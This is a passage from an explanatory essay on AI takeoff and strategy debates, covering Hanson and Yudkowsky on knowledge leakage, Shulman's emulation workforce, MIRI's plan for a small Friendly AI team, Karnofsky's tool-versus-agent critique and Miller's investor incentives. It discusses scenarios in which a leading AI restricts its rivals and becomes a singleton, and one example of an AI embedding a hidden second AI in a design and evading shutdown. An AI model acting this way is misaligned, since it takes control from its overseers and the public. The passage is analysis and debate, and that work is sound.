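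Hanson's main objection was that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use it. Suppose a project does a thousandth of its field's research, reads everything its rivals publish and publishes nothing itself. It can use 1,000 units of research a year while its rivals can use 999, so secrecy puts it only 0.1 percent ahead. If it does a third of the research, its rivals can use only the other two-thirds, and secrecy puts it 50 percent ahead. Hanson's argument is therefore strong for a small team in a large field and much weaker for a field with three big companies.

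In "AI Go Foom", Hanson tried to summarise Yudkowsky's argument so that he could answer it. In Hanson's summary, a machine that improves itself grows faster than people do, and whatever grows faster eventually wins, however far behind it starts. Yudkowsky put the argument differently, but leakage matters to this version because the faster grower is sure to win only if others can't copy what makes it fast.

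Hanson thought history supported his view. The first living things left no trace of any competitors, and humans left other apes far behind, but the first farmers and the first industrial countries gained much smaller advantages over their neighbours. He thought these later advantages were smaller mainly because neighbours could copy inventions such as the plough and the steam engine, whereas other apes couldn't copy the genes that gave humans better brains.

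He also listed factors that affect the gap between the best competitor and the rest in any contest. A few crucial design choices, unequal resources and prizes that the winner can grab and defend increase the gap. Leaks, shared standards and dependence on suppliers reduce it. Yudkowsky agreed with every item and added two that he thought mattered a great deal for AI: differences in how competitors are built and how fast a competitor can turn its output into improvements to itself.

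### Shulman's reply: a workforce of copies

Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be software emulations of human brains, so he described how a race to build one would go. In his scenario, dozens of groups try once an attempt with a 1 percent chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. Most fail within a decade, and eventually one produces an emulation that is sane and cooperative. News of the success brings money to its rivals, and since there are probably not many different ways to emulate a brain, Hanson couldn't see how the leader would be much more than a year ahead. The leader then makes its emulations cheaper, mostly through small improvements, and starts to sell them once they cost less than human workers. Selling them risks more leaks, but Hanson thought the revenue would be irresistible. The leader's country might come to dominate the world as much as Britain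 did after the Industrial Revolution, but no more.

A year is a long lead if progress is fast enough, and in a guest post Shulman argued that it could be. Once an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, the project can use its emulations to design better emulations, and the number it can run depends only on its computers. Shulman used three quantities: the stock of knowledge about emulation design (s), the project's hardware (h), and the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run (e), which rises as s rises. Knowledge then grows at the rate

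ds/dt = h × e(s).

Suppose e rises in proportion to s, and s doubles every year on the project's own machines. If a government gives the project ten times as much hardware, s doubles about every five weeks and grows 1,024-fold in a year instead of twofold. But if better knowledge stops making emulations more efficient, ten times the hardware brings only ten times the research. Shulman thought a government could supply the machines by handing over its country's server farms. A private project might pay for them by selling games, music and books made by its emulations, without revealing how they were made.

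Leakage affects this formula through s. A rival that learns everything the leader knows has the same s and can run as many researchers on each computer as the leader does. If it also has more computers, it grows faster than the leader.

Hanson replied that Shulman had made a basic mistake in economics. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $10,000 a year to run and other companies would pay $80,000 a year for its work. A leader that keeps the engineer for its own research gives up $80,000 a year, the same amount a rival would pay to hire it, so the leader has no cost advantage in research. Hanson's argument is correct if the engineers are for hire. If the leader refuses to rent them out, its rivals must keep using people, who are slower and can't be copied. Shulman thought that even a company interested only in profit would gain from waiting to sell, because the technology would be worth far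 more after the company had improved it privately, and a sale might let competitors copy it. Yudkowsky added that many software companies sell a service without ever releasing the code behind it.

Shulman and Hanson also disagreed about whether a project could keep its secrets. Shulman pointed out that armed forces and companies such as Google and the hedge fund Renaissance often keep technical secrets for at least a few months, and his argument didn't require secrets to last for decades. The Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union partly because some of its scientists sympathised with communism, but it was better at keeping secrets from the Nazis. Shulman suggested that a project could copy a few carefully chosen, loyal people to create a workforce of millions with the same aims. Hanson answered that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. He was probably right that copies would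 drift apart as they had different experiences, but Shulman proposed deleting copies that drifted and restarting them from an earlier saved state.

### Chimpanzees, China and the two extremes

Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in his 2013 report. He asked why the country that knows most doesn't pull further and further ahead of the others, if knowledge helps people to find more knowledge. His answer was that its discoveries soon spread to other countries. For example, he said that China's economy was growing at about 8 percent a year, while Australia's grew at about 3 percent, because China could easily import knowledge that richer countries already had.

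The early relatives of humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements did not spread to chimpanzees. Yudkowsky and Hanson gave nearly the same explanation, so the question was whether AI projects would be more like species or more like countries.

An economy growing 8 percent a year needs about 29 years to catch up with one four times its size growing 3 percent a year. Part of China's growth came from building factories and moving people into cities. A rival AI project that learns the leader's method may likewise need months before it can use that method.

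Yudkowsky described two extreme scenarios, one for each answer. He called the second kind of takeoff "global" where this account uses "distributed".

| | Extremely local takeoff | Extremely distributed takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Designs** | AIs differ so much that relearning a skill from data is easier than taking it from another AI | Good designs replace the rest, so AIs can trade improvements freely |
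| **Secrecy** | Leading projects keep most of their research to themselves | Selling an improvement to many AIs earns more than keeping it, so few stay secret |
| **Number of projects** | A few leaders | Very many |
| **Source of progress** | One project finds a basic improvement in its algorithms that no other project has | Each AI gets most of its improvements from other AIs and published research |
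| **Very large AIs** | They keep a single set of goals as they add hardware | They have to split into parts with goals of their own |
| **Those behind** | A late jump in ability turns a small gap into a very large one | They catch up on cheap knowledge, and the leaders don't destroy or absorb them |
| **Result** | The leader can restrict or shut down its rivals and becomes a singleton | Plenty of trade and no worldwide coordination |

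The seven-day lead is part of the local extreme, and it is enough only if several of these conditions hold together. The rival must not already have the crucial algorithm, the leader must not reveal it during that week, and the late jump must give the leader a practical way to stop its rivals before they make the same jump. The distributed extreme also requires several conditions to hold together. One large company could keep its research secret even if all the others traded freely, and Yudkowsky noted that the conditions need not go together.

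Whether leaders leave the others alone is a political question as well as a technical one. Hanson thought people would adopt emulations to make money, as they would any other technology that lowers costs. He said that Shulman's comments about war sounded like "crazy paranoid rants". Shulman answered that he didn't think peace was impossible. He wanted treaties with inspections because he thought a country able to disarm all the others safely would tend to do it.

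A distributed takeoff may not be safer for people than a local one. In 2008, Yudkowsky pointed out that a person can't install an improved brain algorithm, even if AIs trade them. Hanson asked soon afterward why one AI's discoveries would not soon spread to others. Yudkowsky's point doesn't answer that question, since AIs could share everything with each other and still leave humans behind, but it is a serious problem for anyone who finds a distributed takeoff reassuring. In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky compared people in such a world to a poor country whose laws keep out foreign investment. Such a country can stay poor indefinitely while everyone else trades. An AI would have little reason to invest in people unless somebody had built it to care about them.

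### Can high enough returns settle it?

Yudkowsky claimed that if the returns on cognitive reinvestment are large enough, one project wins almost regardless of the other conditions. He illustrated this with an extreme case that he didn't find plausible himself, in which somebody discovers a simple trick that leads to superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) within five seconds. The next project is very unlikely to find the same trick in that time, and the discoverer has no reason to sell it. Even if a rival offered a billion dollars within the first second, the discoverer would gain control of everything by keeping quiet for the other four.

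He allowed one exception, that very large minds might inevitably break up into quarrelling parts. Then there would be no single winner, even if only one project had the trick. He thought this unlikely because he saw no reason why parts of one mind should have selfish goals like those evolution gave people.

His conclusion is hard to dispute over a span of five seconds, but it depends on the length of the span as much as on the size of the returns. Suppose one rival finds the trick independently and at random, after an average gap G of six months behind the leader. If the leader needs time T to make its position safe, the chance that the rival finds the trick within that time is 1 − e^(−T/G).

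| Time the leader needs | Chance that the rival finds the trick first |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1 in 3 million |
| 1 week | 4% |
| 1 month | 15% |
| 6 months | 63% |
| 2 years | 98% |

A trick that makes an AI a million times more capable, but takes two years to use, will probably not stay with one project. With ten rivals, the chance that at least one finds the trick within a week is about 32 percent. Leaks raise that chance, and so does a shared cause, such as a new chip or a published paper that puts several projects on the same track at once.

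High returns can therefore produce a single winner only if they arrive faster than knowledge spreads. Yudkowsky expected them to, and said the size of the returns was the main reason he leaned towards a local takeoff. Hanson could accept the five-second example and still ask why anyone should expect such fast progress.

### Chess programs and a blacksmith

Yudkowsky's other, weaker reason was that AI projects used very different designs. In 2008 he had argued that if two AIs each learned what an apple was, their thoughts would in effect be in different languages, so the AIs couldn't easily trade what they had learned. He added that nobody writing an AI program bought ready-made knowledge to plug into it. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start in many forms and then settle on a few standards, leaving behind people who stick to odd designs. He also thought that an AI would need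 to inherit a great deal of human knowledge, and dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea that raw data and the right mathematical design would be enough.

By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved slightly towards Hanson's view. Programmers had begun to publish the code of strong chess programs, and he accepted that this sharing had undeniably led to faster progress. This and Hanson's argument about standards made him think that a distributed takeoff was "not completely unthinkable", though he still expected a local one.

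Later developments partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Most leading language models now use versions of one design, the transformer, as Hanson's argument about standards would suggest, and they learn from text that contains the inherited human knowledge he thought necessary. In Yudkowsky's favour, training a general design on text is closer to what Hanson called a fantasy, and each company usually trains its own model instead of buying parts of a rival's.

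A blogger at the economics site Econlib (2013) agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all.

Hanson restated his case in 2014, in "I Still Don't Get Foom" on his blog Overcoming Bias, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He defined intelligence as the ability to do many mental tasks, and thought each task needed many separate skills, or modules. An AI much better than the rest of the world at inventing things would then need better versions of thousands of modules, more than one project could produce. He argued that feedback doesn't solve this, because better software also helps everybody outside the project write software, and that a project that hides its work gives up income it could use to grow. He compared the idea of one project inventing superintelligence to someone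 in the year 1000 imagining that a blacksmith would forge "industry" and wave it about in the town square.

Hanson's argument depends on intelligence having no central part that one team can improve. In nine years of working in AI, he had never seen one reasonable choice of overall design make a huge difference over another. But he had left the field twenty years earlier, and he thought software might take centuries to rival people, which now looks much too slow. A general learning method that improves thousands of skills at once would also answer much of his objection, though rivals could still copy the method.

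One reader objected that some great changes come from a new way of seeing a problem and need few new parts. Malcolm McLean, for example, changed world trade by treating the shipping container as the unit of transport. This is a fair objection to the claim that such changes need thousands of inventions. But other shipping companies copied the container, so the example supports Hanson's view that a leader's knowledge leaks to rivals.

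Hanson made an exception for brain emulations. An emulation that almost works is of little use, so the first one that does work could bring a sudden gain.

### Learning from a rival's answers

In these exchanges, neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky discussed distillation, a way knowledge can leak between modern AI companies. When a company sells access to its model, a competitor can send the model many questions, store the answers, and train its own model to give similar ones.

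Training a model on the answers of a company's model can cost far less than the original research. If a competitor collects a million answers of a thousand words each, and the company charges $20 per million words, the competitor gets a billion words of training material for $20,000. It also needs a reasonably good model to start with and enough chips to train it.

Yudkowsky's local scenario, described in 2008, assumed that AI projects would find it easier to relearn from data than to trade thoughts, and that this would preserve the leader's advantage. Two models may have completely different internal representations of an apple, but both can write about it in English. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, therefore avoids the need to match internal representations, and relearning from the leader's model narrows the gap between projects.

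DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that training a model on another model's answers could work well. Alongside R1, it released smaller models, built on other companies' open models, that had become much better at mathematics after training on R1's answers. In this case DeepSeek was sharing its own model's abilities on purpose. The same month, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid. This was a competitor's accusation, and it does not establish how much of DeepSeek's progress came from copying.

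A competitor also learns less from a model's answers than it would from a copy of the model. The answers give it examples of good work, but not the code, the training method or the failed experiments behind that work. Someone who steals the model gets all its abilities at once, though still not the research behind them. A company can make distillation harder by hiding its model's intermediate reasoning and closing the accounts of users who ask suspiciously many questions.

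A leading company can also choose not to sell its best model. Hanson expected the revenue from selling to be too tempting, and a company that needs money for chips has a strong reason to sell early. But a company that thought its new system could soon improve itself would have a reason to wait, which Shulman described in 2008. If it used the system only for its own research, competitors could not train on the system's answers until it had finished.

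## The plan for a small, careful team to build Friendly AI first

Yudkowsky expected that one project might keep its lead and take everything, so it mattered a great deal which project that was. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that the Singularity Institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The most ambitious way to do that was for a small team that put safety first to win the race and build the first powerful AI, which would stop anyone else from building a dangerous one.

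Yudkowsky (2008) set out the reasoning in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. Some need everyone, so a single group that refuses can ruin them. An example is a plan that relies on every AI researcher in the world keeping their AI off the internet. Others need a majority, such as most of a legislature or most countries. A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent, money and determination to complete a particular task.

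He thought strategies that need everyone to cooperate were unworkable. A campaign can win a majority, but it takes a long time and some luck, and he advised people not to try unless they were willing to give their whole lives to it. He thought raising $100 million was also hard, but vastly easier than changing world politics.

Whether a local strategy makes sense for AI depends on what the first AI can do. If it can't cause a catastrophe by itself, and a majority of friendly AIs can protect people from a few unfriendly ones, it is enough for most builders to be careful. Societies already live with a minority of criminals in a similar way. But if the first AI can outgrow everything else before a second one exists, it doesn't help if the builders who come second are careful.

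Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) is a transcript of a meeting at which Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser defended their approach to three critics: Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not dealing with the problem and that he didn't expect this to change, so the mission was to "just go do it". He said the project did not have to be in MIRI's basement, but he had little hope of approaching another AI project thirty years later, when it was about to destroy the world, and handing it results that would make its AI safe. He thought its builders would need to have worked with safety in mind from the beginning.

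### Superhero mathematicians

Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, wrote in a 2012 post, *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, that the team's members would need to be about as good at mathematics as medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad, because the research would require a lot of new mathematics. They would also have to be altruistic, hard-working, unusually rational, and so committed to reducing AI risk that they wouldn't leave for Google or a hedge fund and take dangerous knowledge with them. He called them "superhero mathematicians" and thought the number of people on Earth who qualified "may be very close to 0".

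The institute would therefore have to find people with the required mathematical ability, which Muehlhauser thought was the hardest quality to teach, and train them in rationality and AI risk. It would then try out the most committed and trustworthy ones for three months and keep the best few. He did not say how many people the finished team would need.

The team had to be trustworthy because it would have secrets to keep. Muehlhauser expected most of its work to be on the design of AI in general, and that work could help people who cared less about safety build a dangerous AI. In 2013, Yudkowsky estimated that roughly 10 percent of the work was getting the AI's goals right and the other 90 percent was building the rest of the AI to an unusually rigorous standard.

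In 2012 the institute had less than $1 million a year, far below Yudkowsky's $100 million. Its next steps included hiring a bookkeeper, making slides for major donors and trying to earn more from its annual conference. Muehlhauser also wanted an endowment to pay the core researchers, so their work would not depend on each year's donations.

Some readers doubted the recruiting plan. One said that companies already pursued Olympiad medallists, but a gold medallist replied that in twenty years nobody had contacted him about a project that needed mathematical talent. Another reader raised a more serious objection, that the institute seemed to want one philosophical thinker like Yudkowsky and a group of mathematicians, and asked who would catch the philosopher's mistakes. This reader thought the institute should not build the team unless it could find a second such thinker.

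Muehlhauser didn't think it was obvious that the institute should host such a team. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, his series of posts on strategy, lists forming one as an option alongside raising awareness of safety and studying ways to confine an AI. He thought working towards a team was worthwhile either way, because it would make the institute more competent and bring very able people to the problem.

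### Staying ahead while working more slowly

The team had to solve the Friendly AI problem before anyone else built a powerful AI without solving it. In a footnote to his 2013 report, Yudkowsky called this extra work a significant handicap. Muehlhauser told the critics that the quickest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower programs. A safe system would need a different design from the start, as autopilot software does.

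Suppose, as a made-up example, that a careless project needs 1,000 person-years of work and a safe one needs 1,500. A careless project with 100 people would finish in ten years. A safe team of ten would need 150 years, so its members would have to be 15 times as productive as those on the careless project to finish at the same time.

A small team has a better chance against a larger project if progress depends on rare insights that come one after another, as Sandberg thought, because extra people then don't help much. The team could also start early. But a rival that learns its methods can use them and skip the work on safety, so the team has to keep its discoveries secret until the race ends, which means it gets less help from outsiders.

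Muehlhauser told the meeting that people often asked how a non-profit could build Friendly AI before the rest of the world built AI of any kind, and he called this "quite a reasonable objection". Yudkowsky said he didn't think in those terms, but saw a problem and tried to pull resources towards it. His answer explains why he worked on Friendly AI but gives no reason to expect his team to finish first.

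Karnofsky thought the problem was too big for MIRI, which should try to turn it into an academic field like string theory. Yudkowsky found this much less attractive because he could not picture the world going, within five years, from nobody knowing how to build a general AI to everybody knowing how to build a Friendly one. If nine-tenths of the knowledge is the same for both, a public field will teach careless builders most of what they need before it has finished the part about safety. Karnofsky replied that people had sometimes recognised a technology as dangerous and agreed to hold back until they were ready, often with a government taking control of it. That would make the plan depend on politics again, which Yudkowsky had hoped to avoid.

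Finishing first would not be enough either. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom pointed out that a team which builds a powerful AI and confines it may only have delayed the danger, because other teams are probably not far behind and may be less cautious. Muehlhauser and Salamon therefore looked to the first safe AI to prevent unsafe ones. It would have to do much of the AI Nanny's job within whatever lead the team still had after its safety work.

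### Hanson on friendly projects and friendly products

Hanson thought that talk of friendliness mixed up two problems. In "Friendly Projects vs. Products", a 2008 post in his debate with Yudkowsky, he separated the question of how the winners of a race would treat the losers from the question of whether the machines would obey their makers.

He thought the losers of most technological races ended up only moderately worse off. If a race threatened to leave them much further behind, projects could merge, share information or buy shares in one another. He took the idea from Imperial, a board game about the First World War in which the players are bankers. A banker whose country is under threat can fight the attacker or buy control of it.

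Suppose two AI projects each own 40 percent of the other, and the winner's AI is worth 100. The winner keeps 60 and the loser gets 40, so finishing first is worth only 20 more than finishing second. Without the shares, the difference would be 100, and each project would have a much stronger reason to cut corners.

Hanson thought that projects had fairly strong reasons of their own to avoid building disobedient machines. He saw the main danger as poor judgment, especially among the few most overconfident project leaders. If every project believed that disobedience was a serious danger, they would all test their machines and slow down when they needed to. Designing and advertising a solution was one way to change their minds, but he suggested that prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, might produce a consensus that more people would believe.

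Yudkowsky had said that his main concern was the machines, and owning shares does not help much with that. A 40 percent stake in a company is worth nothing if the company's AI ignores its owners, or if the company becomes powerful enough to ignore the courts. Hanson's point about overconfidence is harder to answer because it also applies to the careful team, since a group that believes it alone understands the danger could be the most mistaken about its own solution.

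### Could the attempt make things worse?

The computer engineer Wei Dai shared the institute's worries about AI but doubted its plan. In a 2011 post, *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies*, he wrote that people seemed barely clever enough to build an unfriendly superintelligence. He argued that building a friendly one is at least as hard, and that it would be a surprising coincidence if both tasks required exactly the same intelligence. If building a friendly one took ten people with an IQ of 200, for example, there would be little point in starting now.

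Dai also thought the risk of building an unfriendly AI by accident was highest for people of middling ability, who are clever enough to build a powerful AI but not clever enough to make it safe. He worried that even the cleverest people alive might be in this group.

He preferred to make smarter people first. Cloning or embryo selection might produce many more people as brilliant as von Neumann, and others could try to delay AI until these people grew up. Drugs or surgery might improve adults, or researchers could enhance brain emulations. He thought that the future would be more likely to keep at least some human values if one of these efforts went wrong than if an AI project did.

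Yudkowsky argued in 2008 against waiting for improved human intelligence before working on Friendly AI. He compared building AI to building a Boeing 747, and improving human intelligence to inflating a bird to the same size. If the plane is easier to build, people who wait for the bird may die waiting. If AI turns out to be far harder than improving human intelligence, he wrote, working on Friendly AI will have done no harm.

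Dai disagreed with the last part. He argued that if unfriendly AI and human enhancement are about equally hard and Friendly AI is much harder, a Friendly AI project takes people and money away from enhancement and makes it more likely that unfriendly AI comes first. The discussion under his post lists several ways this could happen. Competitive people may start their own AI projects when they see somebody else trying. The team's ideas and code may leak, or the team may build an unfriendly AI itself. The team would also find it awkward to campaign against AI while building one.

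These objections fit into a simple formula. Let f be the chance that the careful team finishes first, s the chance that its AI is then safe, and r the chance that the winner's AI is safe if somebody else finishes first. The overall chance of a safe outcome is

fs + (1 − f)r.

In this invented example, the chance would be 20 percent without the careful team, which has a one-in-five chance of winning.

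| What the team's attempt does | s | r | Chance of a safe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others carry on as before | 50% | 20% | 26% |
| Others hurry, or use leaked work | 50% | 10% | 18% |
| Others carry on as before, but the team is overconfident | 10% | 20% | 18% |

The team loses four times out of five, so its effect on everyone else matters a lot. Even if its own AI had a 50 percent chance of being safe, the team would do more harm than good if it pushed r below 12.5 percent.

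Dai's own plan also had problems. Several readers thought that knowledge could make up for intelligence, so people clever enough to invent windmills might eventually invent space shuttles. This is plausible over 500 years, but Dai was thinking of the next hundred at most. Another reader pointed out that very clever people might decide to speed up AI instead of making it safe. They would also take time to grow up. A genius whose parents had chosen the embryo in 2011 would be about fourteen now, so Dai's plan needed a long delay in AI, which somebody would still have had to arrange.

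Muehlhauser's post left open whether the institute would build a Friendly AI, and the institute could study the problem for years before deciding. But the research would produce dangerous knowledge and a group of people whose careers depended on using it. Anyone who disagreed with a decision to stop could leave and start a rival project.

### Karnofsky's critique and the argument over tools

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell did not recommend donating to the institute. He thought its work might even increase the risk from AI. He imagined that the institute had built a superintelligent AI with a formal argument that its goals were friendly, and that 100 of the world's most able and relevant experts had checked the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 percent if the institute then switched the AI on, because nobody could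 have tested the theory against reality. The institute in this scenario is an example of the overconfident team in the table.

Karnofsky suggested that AI might develop differently. Google Maps plans a route far better than a person can, but it leaves the driving to the user. He called such a program a tool, as opposed to an agent, which carries out its plans itself. Most software worked like a tool, and he thought a very powerful AI could too. People could read its plans before following them, and could use it to help work out how to build a safe agent.

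Muehlhauser read a draft and graciously told Karnofsky that he generally thought the complaints were either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence as an organisation, or wrong in ways the institute had never clearly explained in writing. He put the complaint about tools in the second group.

Yudkowsky replied a few weeks later that Google Maps is safe because its job is narrow. The driver wants the fastest route and can see at a glance whether the answer makes sense. A plan to cure a disease has too many consequences for anyone to read through, so the AI has to decide which ones are worth mentioning. Doing this well requires knowing what people care about, which is a large part of the Friendly AI problem. He added that outsiders kept proposing different designs, each thinking their own was obviously safe, and that the world needed specialists to examine these proposals.

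They returned to the subject at the 2013 meeting. Yudkowsky imagined people asking an AI to design a facility that could make a cure for malaria. The design might contain the code for a second, smaller AI, under a label such as "malaria curing efficiency modulator". The first AI would explain the design without hiding anything, but the explanation would be too hard to follow, and people would go ahead because they wanted to cure malaria.

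Amodei thought they would catch this by asking the AI what would happen with and without the extra component, because the two forecasts would soon look very different. Yudkowsky answered that somebody might have stopped the AI from looking more than a year ahead, as a safety measure. He compared the whole approach to whack-a-mole, because a designer who blocks one way for a powerful system to gain resources or avoid being switched off will find another opening up.

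Both men eventually agreed that a lot depended on transparency, or how easily people could see what an AI was doing inside. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, transparency would be the reason. He also accepted that an AI without goals might be possible, but thought it would take 50 years longer than Friendly AI because it couldn't help to design itself.

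Karnofsky thought Friendly AI was so hard that people had almost no chance of solving it without a powerful tool to help them, and that they should work on it by experimenting on a real AI. Later events have supported him on experimentation, since most safety research now consists of experiments on existing AI systems. The distinction between tools and agents has held up less well. A language model that answers questions becomes an agent when it is connected to software that can act on its answers, and companies have done this because customers will pay for finished work. In a race, a project that waits for a person to check each step is at a disadvantage, just as Yudkowsky's careful team would be.

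Karnofsky also rejected a common argument for donating to the institute in 2012. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the institute's supporters he had met said the stakes were so large that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity in the world. The institute's own representatives did not rely on this argument. The formula gives another reason to be wary of it, because a small chance of doing good is not a good reason to fund a project that has a larger chance of doing harm.

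### Who would control the winner?

If the plan worked, a few unelected people would decide what the most powerful machine in the world was for. One commenter in *The Need for Human Friendliness*, an online discussion of whether such people could be trusted, thought the question could wait because a selfish team and an altruistic one would have to do nearly the same work to avoid a disaster. The commenter also thought that even a world under Yudkowsky's personal rule would probably be better than the present one. For the longer term, the commenter suggested putting microphones and cameras on the main researchers and having a hundred volunteers watch them.

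Those volunteers would also see the team's secrets. A larger team has the same problem. Five friends can agree to do almost anything, while a hundred strangers are more likely to object or call a journalist, but also more likely to leak the design.

Yudkowsky's answer was to take the decision away from the builders. Under his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would work out what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, and act on that. This would be much fairer than letting the team write down its own wishes. However, the builders would still choose whose wishes to count and how to combine them, and a dishonest team could count only its own. If the project was secret, outsiders couldn't check whose wishes the team had counted.

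A government that discovered the project would also be unable to tell whether the group meant to save the world or take it over. Either way, it would see a private group secretly building an AI that could stop every other country from building one. The government might seize the project, sabotage it or start a bigger one, so a team that set out to end the race could bring in the competitors it most needed to avoid.

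### What became of the plan

MIRI turned to technical research at the start of 2013. Muehlhauser told the critics that other groups had taken over much of its earlier work, and that trying to solve the technical problem was the only way to answer some questions about strategy. He also found that mathematics attracted cleverer people than strategy did. MIRI held workshops and published open problems, including how to design an AI that does not resist being switched off, but it never reached the stage of building a Friendly AI.

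In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep much of its new research private by default, as the original plan had intended. Two years later it reported that this research had progressed less than it had hoped. Its January 2024 strategy update said that the field was very unlikely to learn how to control superhuman AI in time, and MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. It now wants governments to agree to stop the most advanced AI development. In the terms Yudkowsky used in 2008, MIRI replaced a local strategy with one that needs the cooperation of most, and perhaps all, of the world's powerful countries.

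Other organisations took up the idea that a careful group should lead. OpenAI's founders wrote in their December 2015 announcement that when human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. But they kept little else of the plan. OpenAI promised to publish its work and set out to build AI by experiment, without waiting for a complete theory of how to make it safe.

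OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence what happens, because arguing for safety and good policy would not be enough. It also warned of a race late in AI development that leaves no time for precautions. If another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building general AI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start helping it. This unusual promise directly addresses the problem of two careful teams racing each other. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether the other project qualified, when it had a lot to lose by saying yes.

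Amodei, who had argued with Yudkowsky in 2013, later worked at OpenAI and left with several colleagues to co-found Anthropic in 2021. In its 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic argued that some of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, so safety researchers need access to such systems. This argument nearly reverses the 2012 plan, in which the theory had to come first. It also gives a safety-minded company a reason to stay in the race by building more capable models.

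Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded with two others in 2024, is closer to what Muehlhauser described. In its founding statement, the company promised a small team of the best engineers and researchers, with safe superintelligence as its only product and no short-term commercial pressure. It also said it would advance its AI's abilities as fast as possible while making sure that safety stayed ahead. Muehlhauser's team would have had to slow down whenever the theory fell behind. The company did not say in the statement what it would do if that happened while a rival was about to finish.

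## James Miller in 2012: why a company might accept the risk

In *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* (2012), James Miller, an economist at Smith College in Massachusetts, argued that investors could push a company towards a more dangerous AI even if nobody else was trying to build one. A company that promises to ignore commercial pressure still has to raise money, and what suits its investors may be bad for everybody else. The chapter is in Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses*, the book for which Shulman and Armstrong had written their 2011 abstract. Miller wrote that he had only applied basic microeconomics, without looking for worst cases, and that many of the resulting predictions were "horrific".

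### What a shareholder counts

Miller assumed that a company trying to build a general AI would meet one of three outcomes. It might fail and lose its investors' money. It might succeed and earn trillions from an AI that writes software, develops drugs and looks after the elderly, which he called "riches". Or its AI might undergo an intelligence explosion that makes all earlier investments worthless, which he called "foom".

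An intelligence explosion could make investments worthless by killing everyone, by making everything so plentiful that nobody needs money, or by giving power to someone who redistributes wealth regardless of who owned it before. An investor who considers only financial returns would therefore treat utopia and extinction as the same outcome.

| Outcome | Shares in the company | Government bond | Everyone else |
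|---|---|---|---|
| **Failure** | Lose their value | Keeps its value | Little change |
| **Riches** | Make a huge profit | Keeps its value | Probably gain a lot |
| **Explosion that creates a utopia** | Worthless | Worthless | Gain enormously |
| **Explosion that kills everyone** | Worthless | Worthless | Lose everything |

An investor does better with the shares if the company gets rich and with the bond if it fails. The choice makes no difference after an explosion, so the investor can ignore that outcome when choosing. In Muehlhauser's interview *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, Miller compared this to betting on whether a huge asteroid will hit the Earth. You should be willing to bet everything you own that it will miss, because if you are wrong, nobody will be alive to collect.

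Investors want to stay alive, but Miller assumed that each of them is too small to affect what the company does. Even buying $100 million of IBM shares would not change IBM's share price for long, because other people would sell until the price was back where it started. An investor who refuses to buy shares in a dangerous AI company is in as much danger as one who buys them, but only the buyer can profit.

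Suppose that two designs each have a 1 percent chance of riches and a 1 percent chance of an explosion, but an explosion would create a utopia with the first design and kill everyone with the second. Small investors would be equally happy with either, and would prefer the deadly design if it were slightly cheaper.

Economists call harm to outsiders, such as pollution, a negative externality. A factory's owners don't care much about smoke that other people breathe, but they don't gain from it. Miller pointed out that an AI company, by contrast, might find it easier to raise money if its design was more likely to destroy the world.

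### A riskier design that investors prefer

This example uses invented numbers because none of Miller's own cases raises both the chance of profit and the chance of extinction. A company can choose a careful design or a risky one. Either way, each $1,000 invested pays $20,000 if the company succeeds and nothing if it fails. A government bond pays back $1,000 in any world where money still has value.

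| | Careful design | Risky design |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of riches | 4% | 6% |
| Chance of failure | 96% | 74% |
| Chance of extinction | 0% | 20% |
| Chance of riches if money still has value | 4% | 7.5% |
| Average payment per $1,000 if money still has value | $800 | $1,500 |

Investors would buy the bond rather than fund the careful design, but they would fund the risky design. The higher chance of success accounts for $400 of the difference, because it raises the average payment from $800 to $1,200. The other $300 comes from the risk of extinction, which replaces some of the failures in which investors would have done better with the bond.

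Society should make the opposite choice. If success is worth $100 trillion to the whole world and each of eight billion lives is worth $1 million, the risky design's extra chance of success is worth $2 trillion, while its risk of extinction costs $1,600 trillion. Society should prefer the careful design unless the risky one has less than a 1-in-4,000 chance of killing everybody. Investors have no such limit, and if the chances of riches stay the same, the shares become more attractive relative to the bond as the danger increases.

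The company in this example has no rival, so the problem would remain even if a treaty left only one AI company in the world, or if competing projects bought shares in one another, as Hanson suggested. Miller introduced rivals only later in the chapter, and expected them to make each company accept even more risk. He reasoned that a company can ignore the cases in which AI is so easy to build that somebody else will destroy the world anyway. It should plan for the cases in which AI is hard to build, which require a more powerful design.

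He pushed the argument about investors much further than the example does. Drug companies test huge numbers of compounds in the hope that a few will work. An AI company could similarly write thousands of programs that improve themselves and hope that one of them makes it rich. In the chapter that Eden and colleagues published, Miller compared two plans:

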